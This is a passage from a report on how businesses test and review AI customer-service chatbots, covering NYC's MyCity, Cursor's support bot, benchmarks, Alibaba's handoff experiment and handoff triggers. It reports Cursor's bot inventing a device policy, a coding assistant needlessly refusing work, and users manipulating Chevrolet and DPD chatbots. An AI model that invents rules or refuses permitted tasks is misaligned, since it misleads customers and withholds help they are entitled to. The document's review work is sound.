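New York could have collected real questions more safely in a closed trial. It could have invited a few hundred business owners, told them they were testing the chatbot, and had lawyers check each answer before anyone acted on it. Los Angeles avoided the problem by using chatbots without a large language model and closely curating their content. This approach rules out invented conclusions, but it leaves Los Angeles with the same problem of outdated scripts that Air Canada had.

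### What a warning label can do

At first, a small note on the chatbot's page, which promised "official NYC Business information", warned that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". After The Markup's investigation, the city labelled the chatbot a "beta product" more prominently and told visitors to check its answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. The city had apparently not made sure that the chatbot's answers matched the new warning.

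A warning can prompt a careful user to check before acting. It may also help the operator in court, because a customer who ignored a clear warning could find it harder to prove, as Moffatt had to, that relying on the answer was reasonable. But a warning doesn't make the answers more accurate. In late 2025, two years after launch, the city still had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta testing.

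Checking is also harder than the warning implied. The city told users to follow the links in the answers, but many answers had none. A link under the tips answer might have led to a correct page on tip reporting, and a busy restaurant owner could easily have taken that page as confirmation. Andrew Rigie, who represents the city's restaurants and bars, said it "defeats the purpose" if he has to ask his lawyers whether an answer is right.

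Only the person using the chatbot sees the warning, but a wrong answer can harm people who never saw it. If an employer believes the answer about tips, the waiters lose money, and if a landlord believes the one about vouchers, a family loses an apartment. For questions like these, the city could have had the chatbot quote the official rule and give a phone number for advice, without drawing its own conclusion. Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that in October 2026 the city proposed a stricter standard for companies than a warning label, which would require their customer-service chatbots to avoid repeatedly giving incorrect information.

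## Cursor's invented device rule, and how limits on an assistant are reviewed

MyCity's false answer about tips was based on a real page. In April 2025, the email assistant for Cursor, a program that helps developers write code with AI, told customers about a security rule that the company said it didn't have.

The customers had written in because Cursor kept logging them out when they switched computers. According to eWeek, a reply signed "Sam" said that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". The reply also called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy, as Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025). Sam was an AI assistant, but its emails were not labeled as coming from one.

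One customer posted about the reply on Reddit and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Readers believed the rule was real, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Sam had given the same explanation to several customers, according to a New York Times article quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy." As far as the public record shows, Anysphere learned of the false rule from these posts.

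### What logged the customers out

Anysphere had recently changed how Cursor handles sessions, the records that keep a user logged in, to make them more secure. The logouts seem to have come from a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The bug created extra sessions on slow connections, according to a report in The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

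Customers had worked out part of this themselves. In the forum thread *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, a user reported that a single login created more than ten new sessions, which logged out their other device. A user in *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices* found that version 0.48.9 opened over ten sessions at each login, while 0.48.7 opened one. The extra sessions pushed out the older ones. Even two windows on the same computer could log each other out, so Sam's rule about devices did not describe the fault correctly.

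Anysphere fixed the bug, refunded the developer who raised the issue, and began labelling emails written by AI. The label is useful because customers then know that a person might give them a different answer. It doesn't make the answers more accurate, and Truell said AI-assisted replies were still the first filter for support email.

A rule similar to Sam's appeared on Cursor's own forum, although most accounts say that Sam made the rule up from nothing. One reply, apparently from staff, said it was "true you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time" and promised to fix the logouts within 24 hours. A reply in *Clarification on Device Usage Limits for Cursor Pro Account* allowed two or three devices but warned that using them at the same time could get the account restricted. Replies in *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, and to v-machine in *macOs with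 virtualized Fedora*, gave much the same advice.

Someone with a computer at work and another at home could follow a rule of "one machine at a time" but not one of "one device per subscription." Sam may have had the forum's version and garbled it, or may have guessed a rule from the customer's description. Outsiders can't tell which without the log. People made a similar mistake in the first posts of the logout thread, where someone wrote that customers shouldn't use several devices simultaneously and others then complained about a "policy" when they were probably seeing a bug.

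### Which review could have caught it

Boundary review had the best chance of catching the invented rule, because a tester can recreate the situation without knowing about the bug. The tester invents a fault, such as text that turns green whenever the user opens a second window, and asks the assistant for the cause. No document explains the fault, so the assistant should say so and offer to pass the report on. It fails the test if it attributes the fault to a security policy.

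Source review would have helped less. It could have revealed that the forum and the company's leadership described device use differently, and a clear page about device use might have kept Sam from stating the wrong rule. But no page could have explained a bug that was only days old, and reviewers checking the documents can't find a false sentence that first appears in the model's email.

Handoff review would not have caught the invented rule, because Sam's email gave a complete explanation and expressed no doubt, so there was no reason for a handoff. A language model can write an invented rule as fluently as a real one, so a low-confidence trigger like Nubank's helps only if the confidence score drops when the model invents something. Checking whether a passage supports each claim is a better safeguard, but a careless check might have accepted the forum's "one machine at a time" as support.

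Customers could have asked for a person but had little reason to, since they thought Sam was one. Those who believed the rule either put up with it or cancelled. In both cases the conversation ended, and a support system could easily have counted the question as resolved.

Staff reviewing a sample of answers might have found the email eventually. If Sam sent the false rule to five customers and staff read a random 1% of answers, they had about a 5% chance of reading at least one of the five. The reviewer would also have needed to know that the rule was false, and someone who had seen the forum replies might well have approved the answer.

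### How boundary review works

The reviewer first lists what customers are likely to ask for, and decides for each request what the assistant may say and do. For a fictional software company, part of the list might look like this:

| Request | What the assistant may say | What it may do | When it hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many computers can I use? | The rule on the current device page | Nothing | The page is missing or unclear |
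| Why does the program log me out? | Faults that engineers have confirmed | Show the customer's active sessions | No confirmed fault matches |
| Can I have my money back? | The published refund terms | Refund up to $40, once per customer per year | The customer asks for more, or asks again |
| When will you add this feature? | What the company has already released | Record the request | The customer needs a date for a contract |

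Companies can easily overlook what the assistant is allowed to say. Developers have to list the actions it can take because each one needs a tool, but the assistant can state a policy or promise a date without one.

The next decision is how the assistant should handle questions that no document answers. "Say so if you don't know" is a weak instruction because it depends on the model detecting when it lacks an answer. A stricter instruction is to state a rule, price, deadline or cause of a fault only when the assistant can quote a passage that contains it. The company could then use software to check for the quotation. Requiring a quotation for every sentence would go too far. A customer who asks how to copy a file doesn't need an official passage, and refusing to explain would be unhelpful without improving safety.

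Reviewers then try to make the assistant break the rules. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with everything customers said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot accepted. The dealer didn't sell him the car. The chatbot couldn't sell anything, so a review that covered only the actions it could take would have found no problem.

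Most awkward customers are not trying to trick anyone, so testers should also play customers who leave out their customer number, confidently give a wrong date, change their minds halfway through, or insist that a colleague has already agreed to a refund. For each request that the assistant must refuse, testers should also write a similar one that it must grant, because otherwise an assistant that refuses everybody would pass every test. For example, the shoe shop's assistant should refuse a non-member who asks to return shoes on day 40 but agree when a loyalty member sends the same message.

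Boundary tests, like known-answer tests, need repeating after every change to the assistant, including the addition of a new tool. In January 2024, a customer of the parcel company DPD in Britain got its chatbot to swear at him and write a poem about how useless it was. DPD said the error had followed a system update, and it switched off the AI part of the chatbot. Any tests DPD ran before the update would have revealed little about the updated version.

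*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording, over repeated runs, how often the assistant completes the task, how often it follows the rules, and how often it attempts a prohibited action that something else blocks. It also recommends setting minimum results before testing and keeping the measures separate. Separate measures are useful because an assistant that passes 98% of its tests may have failed every test of the refund limit.

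### An instruction and a software limit

A model may ignore a $40 refund limit in its instructions, but a refund tool with the same limit returns an error for $41 no matter what the customer says. The tool's limit also needs testing, because if it applies to each refund rather than to each customer, the assistant could pay one customer $400 in ten refunds of $40.

In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured how much a related kind of software control can help. (IVR is the telephone system that makes callers press 1 for billing.) They represented each company procedure as a graph, in which every step has its own tools and the result of one step determines the next. A loan assistant, for example, must verify identity and assess risk before a decision. An assistant that skips the risk assessment has broken the procedure, even if the applicant is pleased.

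The JourneyBench test contains 703 simulated customer-service conversations in online shopping, loans and telecommunications. In some of them, a tool fails or the customer lacks necessary information. Each assistant had two versions. One received the entire procedure in a single long instruction, with every condition spelled out. In the other, software gave the model one step at a time, with only the tools for that step, and used the results to choose the next step.

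An assistant scores zero for the conversation if it leaves out a tool call, adds one or makes two in the wrong order. If the sequence is right, its score is the share of inputs it filled in correctly. For example, an assistant that makes all the right calls in the right order and fills in seven of eight inputs correctly scores 0.875.

With the single instruction, GPT-4o averaged 0.564 across the three businesses. With software controlling the steps, it averaged 0.717. The smaller GPT-4o mini rose from 0.437 to 0.649, which put it ahead of the larger model working from the single instruction. GPT-4o's results differed greatly by situation:

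| Situation | Whole procedure in one instruction | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer lacks information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

The software control made almost no difference when customers cooperated and tools worked, so a company that tested only those cases would conclude that the long instruction was good enough. The control helped when something went wrong, because the model with the long instruction often continued to steps it should no longer have been able to reach.

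All the models in this test date from 2024, and current models' scores would probably fall less when a tool fails. Balaji and colleagues also work for Observe.AI, a company that uses the step-by-step design in its clients' contact centres, so they had an interest in the result. Some low scores were the fault of the simulated customer, also a language model, which sometimes made up information or ended the conversation too early. But the basic advantage should last, because a model can't misuse a tool it doesn't have.

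Software control did not prevent every mistake. In one loan conversation, the customer gave a credit score of 720, and both versions reported it as 700, a number that appeared as an example in the tool's description. The steps were all in the right order, so to catch the error the software would have to compare the number with what the customer wrote or, better, with the credit agency's record.

A software limit also has to cover the kind of mistake the assistant makes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examined assistants in τ²-Bench's simulated companies. A simple rule check caught all 11 forbidden changes to the database, while a model grader missed at least 10 of them. This is strong evidence for using fixed checks on actions, though 11 cases is a small sample. But neither a database check nor a refund cap would have stopped Sam's invented rule, which changed no record and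 paid out no money. To control what an assistant says, a company has to rely on instructions, checks against the documents, and people who read the replies.

### Whether people agree on the rules

A limit is hard to test if reviewers disagree about what it means. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared ways of judging assistants in τ²-Bench's simulated companies. Human annotators agreed on whether an assistant had complied with policy in only 65% to 74% of cases. They came to agree only after the researchers narrowed the question to the outcome. None of the automatic evaluators did better than marking every conversation as compliant, and the top-tier model grader did worse when it also had the policy document.

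The researchers propose turning each clause of a policy into a check on recorded events, and separating out the clauses that need interpretation. "No refund more than 30 days after delivery" can be checked this way, but "Refund customers who have had an unreasonable wait" can't be until somebody decides how long is unreasonable. Sending cases under the second rule to a person is safer than letting the model interpret it differently each time.

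People who know the work may also find fault with written procedures. A language model drafted the ten procedure graphs for JourneyBench in under an hour, while experts would have needed weeks to write comparable ones. Five contact-centre workers then answered three yes-or-no questions about each graph: whether the steps were logical and could be carried out from start to finish, whether the descriptions were consistent, and whether the difficulty was appropriate. Only 4 of the 10 graphs were approved by all five workers on every question. If four approvals out of five had been enough, 7 would have passed.

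The 60% failure rate is a poor guide to how many AI-written procedures are faulty or would fail a company's review. With only ten graphs, the long-run pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. A graph could also fail for being too easy, which is a problem in a benchmark but is good in a refund procedure. Passing also required a yes from every reviewer on every question. If each reviewer said yes to each question about a sound graph 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 46% of sound graphs would get all 15 yeses. The experiment still gives a company good reason to have several experienced staff read a drafted procedure.

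### How well current models follow rules

The best-known public tests of rule-following in customer service are τ-bench and its successors. Each task combines a customer's identity, a goal and a database (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). The shop in the original τ-bench has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, 7 of which can change records (*CAST*, 2026). In the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, the assistant must refuse requests that break the policy and carry out permitted ones correctly. It passes only if the final records are right and the conversation meets written conditions (*PolicyGuide*, 2026).

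The tests also use pass^k to measure how consistently the assistant succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that *k* separate attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an assistant succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, its pass^k for that task is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With three successes in four attempts, pass^1 is 75%, pass^2 is 50% (3/6), and pass^4 is zero.

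Two assistants with the same average can differ greatly on this measure. If one always solves half of the tasks and always fails the other half, while another solves every task half the time, both have a pass^1 of 50%. The first also has a pass^4 of 50%, but the second has about 6%. A company can use the first by having staff handle the kinds of request it fails, but this won't work with the second because any request may go wrong. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the tests to Southeast Asian languages, shows this difference by dividing the repeated-success rate by the single-attempt rate. The first assistant scores 1 and the second 0.125.

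Scores on the older tasks are now very high. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 first on the telecom tasks with 99.3%, and GPT-5.4 with 98.9%. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* listed Claude Opus 4.6 first on the original retail tasks with 91.9% as of August 20, 2026. Models have improved since those tables appeared, and these tests probably no longer distinguish the best ones very well.

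Assistants still fail many tasks on harder tests. Sierra reported that, in March 2026, the best model in the simulated bank, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on the first attempt but only 9.3% on all four. The second rate is about 36% of the first, so the model's successes were far from dependable. The top score on the banking test has since roughly doubled. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems in October on 555 tasks in managing customer records. An assistant passed a task only if it met every condition set for it, which could include leaving certain records untouched. The systems passed between 64% and 84% of tasks.

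The telecom score suggests that a good model can follow a clear policy almost every time. The banking score shows how much harder this is when the assistant must first find the relevant rules among hundreds of documents. A real company may be closer to either, depending on how many documents it has and how well it maintains them. Even at 99.3%, an assistant that handled 10,000 requests a day like those in the test would get about 70 wrong. No public score measures whether an assistant follows a particular company's own rules, so a high score can help a company choose a model but is a poor reason to skip boundary review.

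### Limits that stop the wrong customers

Cursor's logouts are a documented case of a limit that blocked legitimate customers. The company had reasons to control sessions, because they affect security and forum replies mention accounts shared among several people. But the faulty version consistently logged out paying customers who had two computers and said they never used both at once. One of them wrote that logging in again every time was "really troublesome".

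A model can also impose a limit that nobody asked for. eWeek reported that a month before Sam's emails, Cursor's coding assistant refused to write code for a user because "that would be completing your work", which is what the product is for. The user could tell that the refusal was needless because they knew what a coding assistant should do. But a bank customer who is told that a fee waiver is unavailable may not know that the bank offers one.

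Software control can add refusals too. In one JourneyBench conversation, a telecom customer's identity check failed because of a server error, and the customer then asked whether there was an outage downtown. The assistant with the long instruction said there was, while the one under software control said it could not check. The benchmark counts the second reply as correct because the procedure puts identity verification first. The procedure was probably too strict, since it is hard to see why anyone should have to prove who they are to learn about an outage in a neighbourhood.

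Reviewers should therefore ask what each limit protects and how it affects a customer who runs into it by mistake. A $40 refund cap protects money, and a customer who requests more can still get help from a person. Requiring identification before sharing outage news protects almost nothing. Tests of permitted requests can reveal an assistant that is stricter than its rules, but someone has to listen to the customers who are turned away to discover that a rule itself is too strict.

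### What the review costs as rules and customers multiply

Two sensible rules can conflict. For example, "Refund any order that arrives more than a week late" conflicts with "Never refund shoes made to order" when a made-to-order pair arrives ten days late. With 40 rules there are 780 pairs to check, which takes 39 hours at three minutes a pair. That is manageable for a company, but adding ten rules, a 25% increase, adds 445 pairs, a 57% increase. Some conflicts appear only when three rules apply together, and 40 rules make 9,880 groups of three. Checking those at the same rate would take 494 hours, and few companies would attempt it. The easiest way to reduce the work is to delete rules that nobody needs.

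Tests add to the work. If a company writes five tests for each of 40 rules, and each test takes 20 minutes to write, all 200 take about 67 hours. Running each test five times produces 1,000 conversations, which take about 33 hours to read at two minutes each. Doing this after each of 24 changes a year takes 800 hours of reading.

Software can reduce the reading by comparing the final records with the expected ones. People must still read replies where the assistant's words could themselves cause harm, because Sam's email would have passed any check of the records. If one test in five needs a human reader, the reading falls to 160 hours a year, and the whole review takes about 266 hours in the first year, plus time to investigate failures.

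Running the tests is cheap by comparison. Balaji and colleagues spent $388.88 on theirs. If that covered all 703 conversations for four models in two designs, each conversation cost about 7 cents to test, or $70 per 1,000. Paying someone $40 an hour to read the same 1,000 conversations would cost over $1,300.

These costs depend on the number of rules and changes, so they stay the same when more customers write in, but the risk grows. An assistant with 1,000 conversations a day gets a one-in-100,000 request about every three months, while one with 100,000 a day gets it about once a day. New customers may also make new kinds of request, because they live in other places, use other products or have read online about a trick that worked on a car dealer's chatbot.

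The safest default for a request outside the list is a handoff, but this gives staff more work. If one conversation in 200 contains such a request, the assistant would hand off 5 a day at the lower volume and 500 at the higher. At ten minutes each, the 500 would take more than 83 hours of staff time a day.

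## Alibaba's field experiment: what staff could repair after a handoff

A handoff helps a customer only if the person taking over can still solve the problem. The best evidence on when that is possible comes from Taobao, the main shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba gave some of its customer-service workers an AI assistant to supervise. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares these workers' chats with those of colleagues who worked without one.

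Taobao had about 38,000 service workers, who worked remotely and earned a fee per chat. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes an earlier AI tool that prepared messages for them. The new assistant wrote to customers directly. It identified the problem from the order and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions, and followed the same standard procedures as staff.

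Alibaba limited the assistant to routine problems, which made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the study. Each eligible chat had a supervising worker who could watch it and take over at any time while also serving other customers. Two monitoring programs could also trigger a handoff, one when it detected signs of frustration and the other when it detected requests that had moved beyond what the assistant could handle.

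None of the study's 647 workers had the assistant from August 1 to 14. From August 15 to 31, a randomly chosen group of 302 had it and the other 345 did not. The researchers compared how much each group's results changed between the two periods. If ratings had fallen by 0.1 points among workers without the assistant and by 0.5 among those with it, the researchers would have attributed the extra 0.4 to the assistant. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between workers and of events that affect everybody, such as a sale.

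### Faster chats and lower ratings

According to the paper, the assistant shortened eligible chats by 16.8% and lowered customers' ratings by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within a week did not clearly change.

The 16.8% figure is slightly too high. The researchers analysed the natural logarithm of chat duration and found a change of −0.168, which corresponds to a drop of 15.5% (1 − e^−0.168). The gap grows with the size of the effect, so it matters more for some of the later results.

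At Taobao, 43% of all chats led to a repeat contact. In the main analysis, the share among eligible chats was 2.3 percentage points higher with the assistant, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, the difference was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The assistant may have left slightly more problems unsolved, and there is no sign that it left fewer.

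Meanwhile, the same workers did better in the chats they handled entirely themselves. These chats became about 2% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.091 points, apparently because workers switched between customers less often. They far outnumbered eligible chats, so the average rating across all chats showed no clear change. A manager who judged satisfaction only by that average would have seen no sign that faster service had come with less satisfied customers, even though customers in eligible chats were much less satisfied. Alibaba extended the assistant to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

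### What staff could and could not repair

The researchers then sorted 11,069 supervised chats by whether and why a person took over. They paired each one with a similar chat that a worker without the assistant had handled alone. The matching used twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's earlier ratings, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message sounded. Converting the durations from logarithms gives these differences:

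| How the chat went | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical handoff: the request went beyond the assistant's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional handoff: the software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.928 lower |
| Takeover begun by staff | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.524 lower |
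| No handoff | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.858 lower |

Alibaba chose routine problems for the assistant, but a person still took over about two thirds of the chats. After technical handoffs, staff did roughly as well as colleagues who had handled similar chats from the start, though they took longer.

One chat in the paper shows a successful repair. A customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The assistant replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. The worker who took over found that the refund request had left out a service fee and returned the rest of the money, and the customer thanked the worker.

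Emotional handoffs went much worse. These chats took about 50% longer, more customers came back with the same problem, and ratings fell by almost one point. When staff stepped in on their own initiative, ratings also fell, but by less, and repeat contacts may have declined.

### Why late handoffs went badly

The frustration monitor usually triggered a handoff late in the chat, after the customer's messages had become more negative. Technical handoffs and staff takeovers came much earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers who are handed an angry customer expect to fail and so make less effort. They compare this to learned helplessness, the psychological theory that people stop trying once they learn that their actions make no difference.

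The records offer some support. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional handoff, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. A language model that rated the transcripts judged workers proactive in 44% of chats after emotional handoffs and 58% after technical ones. It also rated their solutions lower after emotional handoffs, but their empathy about the same. Human annotators checked 500 of the model's ratings on each measure and mostly agreed with them.

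But fewer messages can also mean that less was left to do, because the assistant had already asked for the order number and the details. Pay may have played a part too. The paper mentions a quality bonus only for chats that the assistant was not allowed to take, so workers may have had little financial reason to spend extra time on a difficult eligible chat.

The comparison by type of handoff is also weaker evidence than the main results, because Alibaba randomly assigned workers but not handoffs. The researchers matched chats on how they began, but frustration developed later. The emotional handoffs therefore involve customers who became upset, while the matched chats include many customers who would have stayed calm with either a person or the assistant. Some of the upset customers would have been just as upset with a person, so the drop of 0.928 points probably overstates the harm done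 by the assistant and the late handoff.

Staff takeovers have a similar problem because workers may have stepped in mostly where they thought they could help. That would make early takeovers look more effective than they would be if the company required them everywhere. A company could test the effect of timing by making the frustration trigger more sensitive in a random half of its chats. Similar customers would then reach a person at different points, and the company could compare their outcomes.

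### The loss that handoffs did not reveal

Chats without a handoff were about half as long as similar chats with a person, and their ratings were 0.858 points lower. Nothing in these chats had set off either monitor or prompted the supervisor to step in, so if anything they should have been easier than the chats they were matched with. The weakness of the matching therefore makes the difference in ratings more convincing.

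Multiplying each rating change by its share of chats gives an average loss of about 0.45 points, which is close to the 0.412 from the randomised comparison. Chats without a handoff account for about two thirds of that loss, and staff would not have read any of them even if they had reviewed every handoff.

What customers disliked about them is uncertain. Repeat contacts were no more common than with human workers, so Wang and colleagues think customers probably disliked the assistant's style of communication. That is plausible, but repeat contacts may not reveal unflagged errors like Cursor's invented device rule. Some of the shorter chats may also have ended because the customer gave up. Somebody would have to read a sample of them to find out.

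Customers rated only 17% of the chats in the study. The comparison for chats without a handoff uses 1,208 rated chats, and the comparison for emotional handoffs uses 446. Customers of both groups of workers left ratings at similar rates, so the drop is less likely to have come from a change in who responded. Customers who gave no rating may still have felt differently from those who did.

The assistant also dates from 2024. A better one might reduce the drop in ratings, so customer satisfaction needs to be measured separately for newer assistants, such as Nubank's.

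### How well a trigger picks the right conversations

A handoff trigger's recall is the share of conversations needing a person that it hands over, and its precision is the share of handed-over conversations that needed a person. A trigger that hands over every conversation has perfect recall but poor precision. One that responds only to the words "I want a human" probably has high precision but poor recall.

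*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that the British bank NatWest developed for customers reporting fraud, scams or disputed payments. The assistant asks about the case and sends the customer to the right team. A separate model looks for customers who want to end the chat or seem vulnerable, and directs them to other help, such as a phone line to specialists. In the bank's tests, this model's precision and recall both exceeded 90%.

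A trigger with these good scores can still leave many customers without help. Suppose 5,000 out of 100,000 conversations need a person. A trigger with 90% recall hands over 4,500 of those 5,000 and misses 500. If its precision is also 90%, it hands over 5,000 conversations in total, 500 of them needlessly.

NatWest's scores may also be higher than a company would get with real customers, because the bank tested the model on prepared trigger phrases and a distressed customer may not use anything like them. Precision also depends on how many conversations need a person. Suppose half of the conversations in a test do, and a trigger scores 90% on both precision and recall. It then hands over 10% of the conversations that don't need a person. At the same rates, if only 5,000 out of 100,000 conversations need a person, the trigger will hand over 4,500 of those and 9,500 of the others, so its precision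 will be only 32%.

A company can measure precision by asking staff whether each handoff was necessary. Measuring recall is harder because someone has to look for missed cases among the conversations that never reached staff. In the example with 90% precision, 95,000 conversations stay with the assistant, including 500 that should have been handed off. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 95,000 at random would expect to find about five missed cases, which is enough for only a rough estimate.

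Frustration is particularly hard to judge. At NatWest, human experts and a model grader agreed on 79% to 92% of yes-or-no ratings for matters such as factual accuracy and compliance, but on only about 60% for empathy and frustration, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) studied this problem at Taobao in *Time to Transfer*, before large language models became common in customer service. They had experts read 7,500 chats from the platform and mark each message at which a person should take over, for reasons such as an unsatisfactory answer, an annoyed customer or a repeated question. Their software's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 67% on chats about clothing and 69% on chats about makeup. They also proposed a measure that gives partial credit for a handoff one or two messages too early or too late, since a slightly early handoff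 takes some staff time but may spare the customer a useless reply.

Even a trigger that sounds simple can be hard to apply. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested the rule that an assistant should hand over once a customer has raised the same unresolved request three times, in whatever words. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, correctly judged whether an assistant had followed the rule in 56% of cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 did so in 89%. When the researchers split the rule into small questions for the model and used ordinary code to combine the answers, GPT-5.4 nano was correct in 82% of cases. A company that wants a cheap model to monitor every conversation should probably write its triggers this way.

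### How cautious a trigger should be

The right balance between missed and needless handoffs depends on what each costs. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) expresses this as a rule. If the assistant is right with probability *p* and an error costs *E*, letting it answer costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average. A handoff costs *S* in staff time, so it is cheaper when *p* is below 1 − *S*/*E*.

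If a handoff costs $5 and a wrong answer about delivery costs $20, the assistant should hand over when it is less than 75% likely to be right. If a wrong answer about a stolen card costs $500, it should hand over when it is less than 99% likely to be right. A single confidence threshold will therefore be too cautious for some requests and too lax for others. The rule assumes that staff always get the answer right, which makes handoffs look somewhat better than they are.

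It also needs an accurate estimate of *p*, and models often lack one. The same researchers tested eight models on tasks outside customer service, such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons. They also differed widely in how cautious they were when told a prediction's likely accuracy. GPT-5-mini usually acted once the stated accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano usually handed over until it reached 91%.

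Instructions helped, at least for models that could reason before deciding. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a handoff and let it reason more, the share of its decisions that followed the cost rule rose from 65% to 87%. Newer models may judge their own accuracy better, but a company that switches models should measure its handoffs again, because the new model may hand over far more or fewer conversations under the same instructions.

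### From a handoff to a fix

Handoff review starts with the customer's immediate problem. The staff member needs the conversation, the customer's records, and a list of anything the assistant has already done or promised. Current products pass on some of this. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant data, Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the full email thread, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. The paper found no evidence that any of these products checks whether the staff member has understood the material.

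A summary saves time but can repeat the assistant's mistake. In the Taobao refund case, an accurate summary of the assistant's replies would have included its mistaken claim that the refund was complete. The worker had to check the payment itself to solve the problem.

After helping the customer, the staff member records why the assistant could not. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and AI systems, suggests reasons such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies, or a limit on the assistant's authority. If one reason becomes more common, the company may have a gap in its documents, an unclear policy, or a limit that is too strict. But these reasons only describe why the assistant stopped, so someone still has to work out what to repair.

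Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a more detailed procedure at a financial trading platform. When a conversation reaches staff, their screen shows the customer's question, the assistant's attempted answer, up to 50 help entries that the search found, and any business rules that seemed to apply. The staff member marks the entry that would have solved the problem, or records that none would. Each finding leads to a different repair:

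| What the staff member finds | Repair |
|---|---|
| No help entry covers the question | Write a new entry or improve the search |
| The right entry was there but ranked too low | Train the ranking software on the right entry and seven wrong ones that ranked high |
| A business rule misled the assistant | Correct the conditions under which the rule applies |
| The evidence was good, but the assistant chose the wrong answer or asked a needless question | Use the right and wrong choices as a training example for the model |

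Before releasing a change, the team replays earlier conversations to check that it helps and does not break answers that were right. At the fictional shoe shop, a staff member who corrects a customer's return deadline would mark the winter notice as the cause of the error. Someone else would remove the notice, replay past questions about returns, and search the log for other customers who got the same wrong answer.

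In an early test with 309 questions, the platform's search put the right help entry among its top 50 results 97% of the time. After ranking, the right entry came first in only 56% of cases. Replacing the model that chose the final answer with GPT-4o changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the team worked on the ranking. On 37 questions kept out of training, the improved ranking put the right entry first 28 times, up from 21.

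The effect on whole conversations was smaller. In a test of 200 conversations, the share in which the assistant got every turn right rose from 86.5% to 88.5% with the better ranking, and to 92.5% when the team also retrained the model that made the final choice. The first gain was four conversations, which could be due to chance. After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of 1,508 conversations with the new assistant to be correct, compared with 79.0% of 1,508 with the older one. Customers had reached the two assistants through different routes, so the groups may have differed.

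These results support sorting failures by cause, but they don't show how much handoff notes contribute. The training examples came from older labelled conversations and replayed tests, and staff began making notes at handoffs only after the launch. Wu and colleagues also had not yet fully checked whether the assistant handed over the right conversations.

A trial at Airbnb offers better evidence that staff can keep such records while they work. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 support workers rated an AI system's suggested replies and noted any missing information in more than 5,000 cases. Each did this for about 11 cases a day and remained as productive as colleagues who did not. Airbnb's model updates took weeks with this process, down from three months with separately labelled data.

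When workers recorded missing information while still serving the customer, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of their notes, compared with 63.9% when they did it afterwards. Timing made little difference to the other ratings. However, Airbnb's workers had hours to reply to each message, and workers in a live chat have much less time to search for a missing document.

If each note takes one minute, 5,000 handoffs require about 83 hours of writing. A company can reduce this by having staff pick a reason from a short list for every handoff and write full notes for only one in ten. It also has to pay staff for the time, because a worker who earns a fee per chat, as on Taobao, loses money by writing careful notes.

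## When handoffs outgrow the staff: queues, reversed job cuts and California's right to a human

On Taobao, every chat the assistant handled already had a worker who could take it over. Many companies instead put customers who need a person into a queue. A queue that works well with 200 handoffs an hour can break down at 220, and managers may get little warning.

### Why waits grow suddenly

Call centres commonly estimate waits with the Erlang C formula, named after Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges in the early 20th century. The formula uses the number of handoffs per hour, the average time staff spend on each, and the number of staff.

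Suppose 200 handoffs arrive per hour and each takes six minutes. That is 1,200 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep 20 people constantly busy. The load, *a*, is therefore 20. If the company has 22 staff (*N*), it has two people's worth of time to spare. The probability that a customer has to wait is

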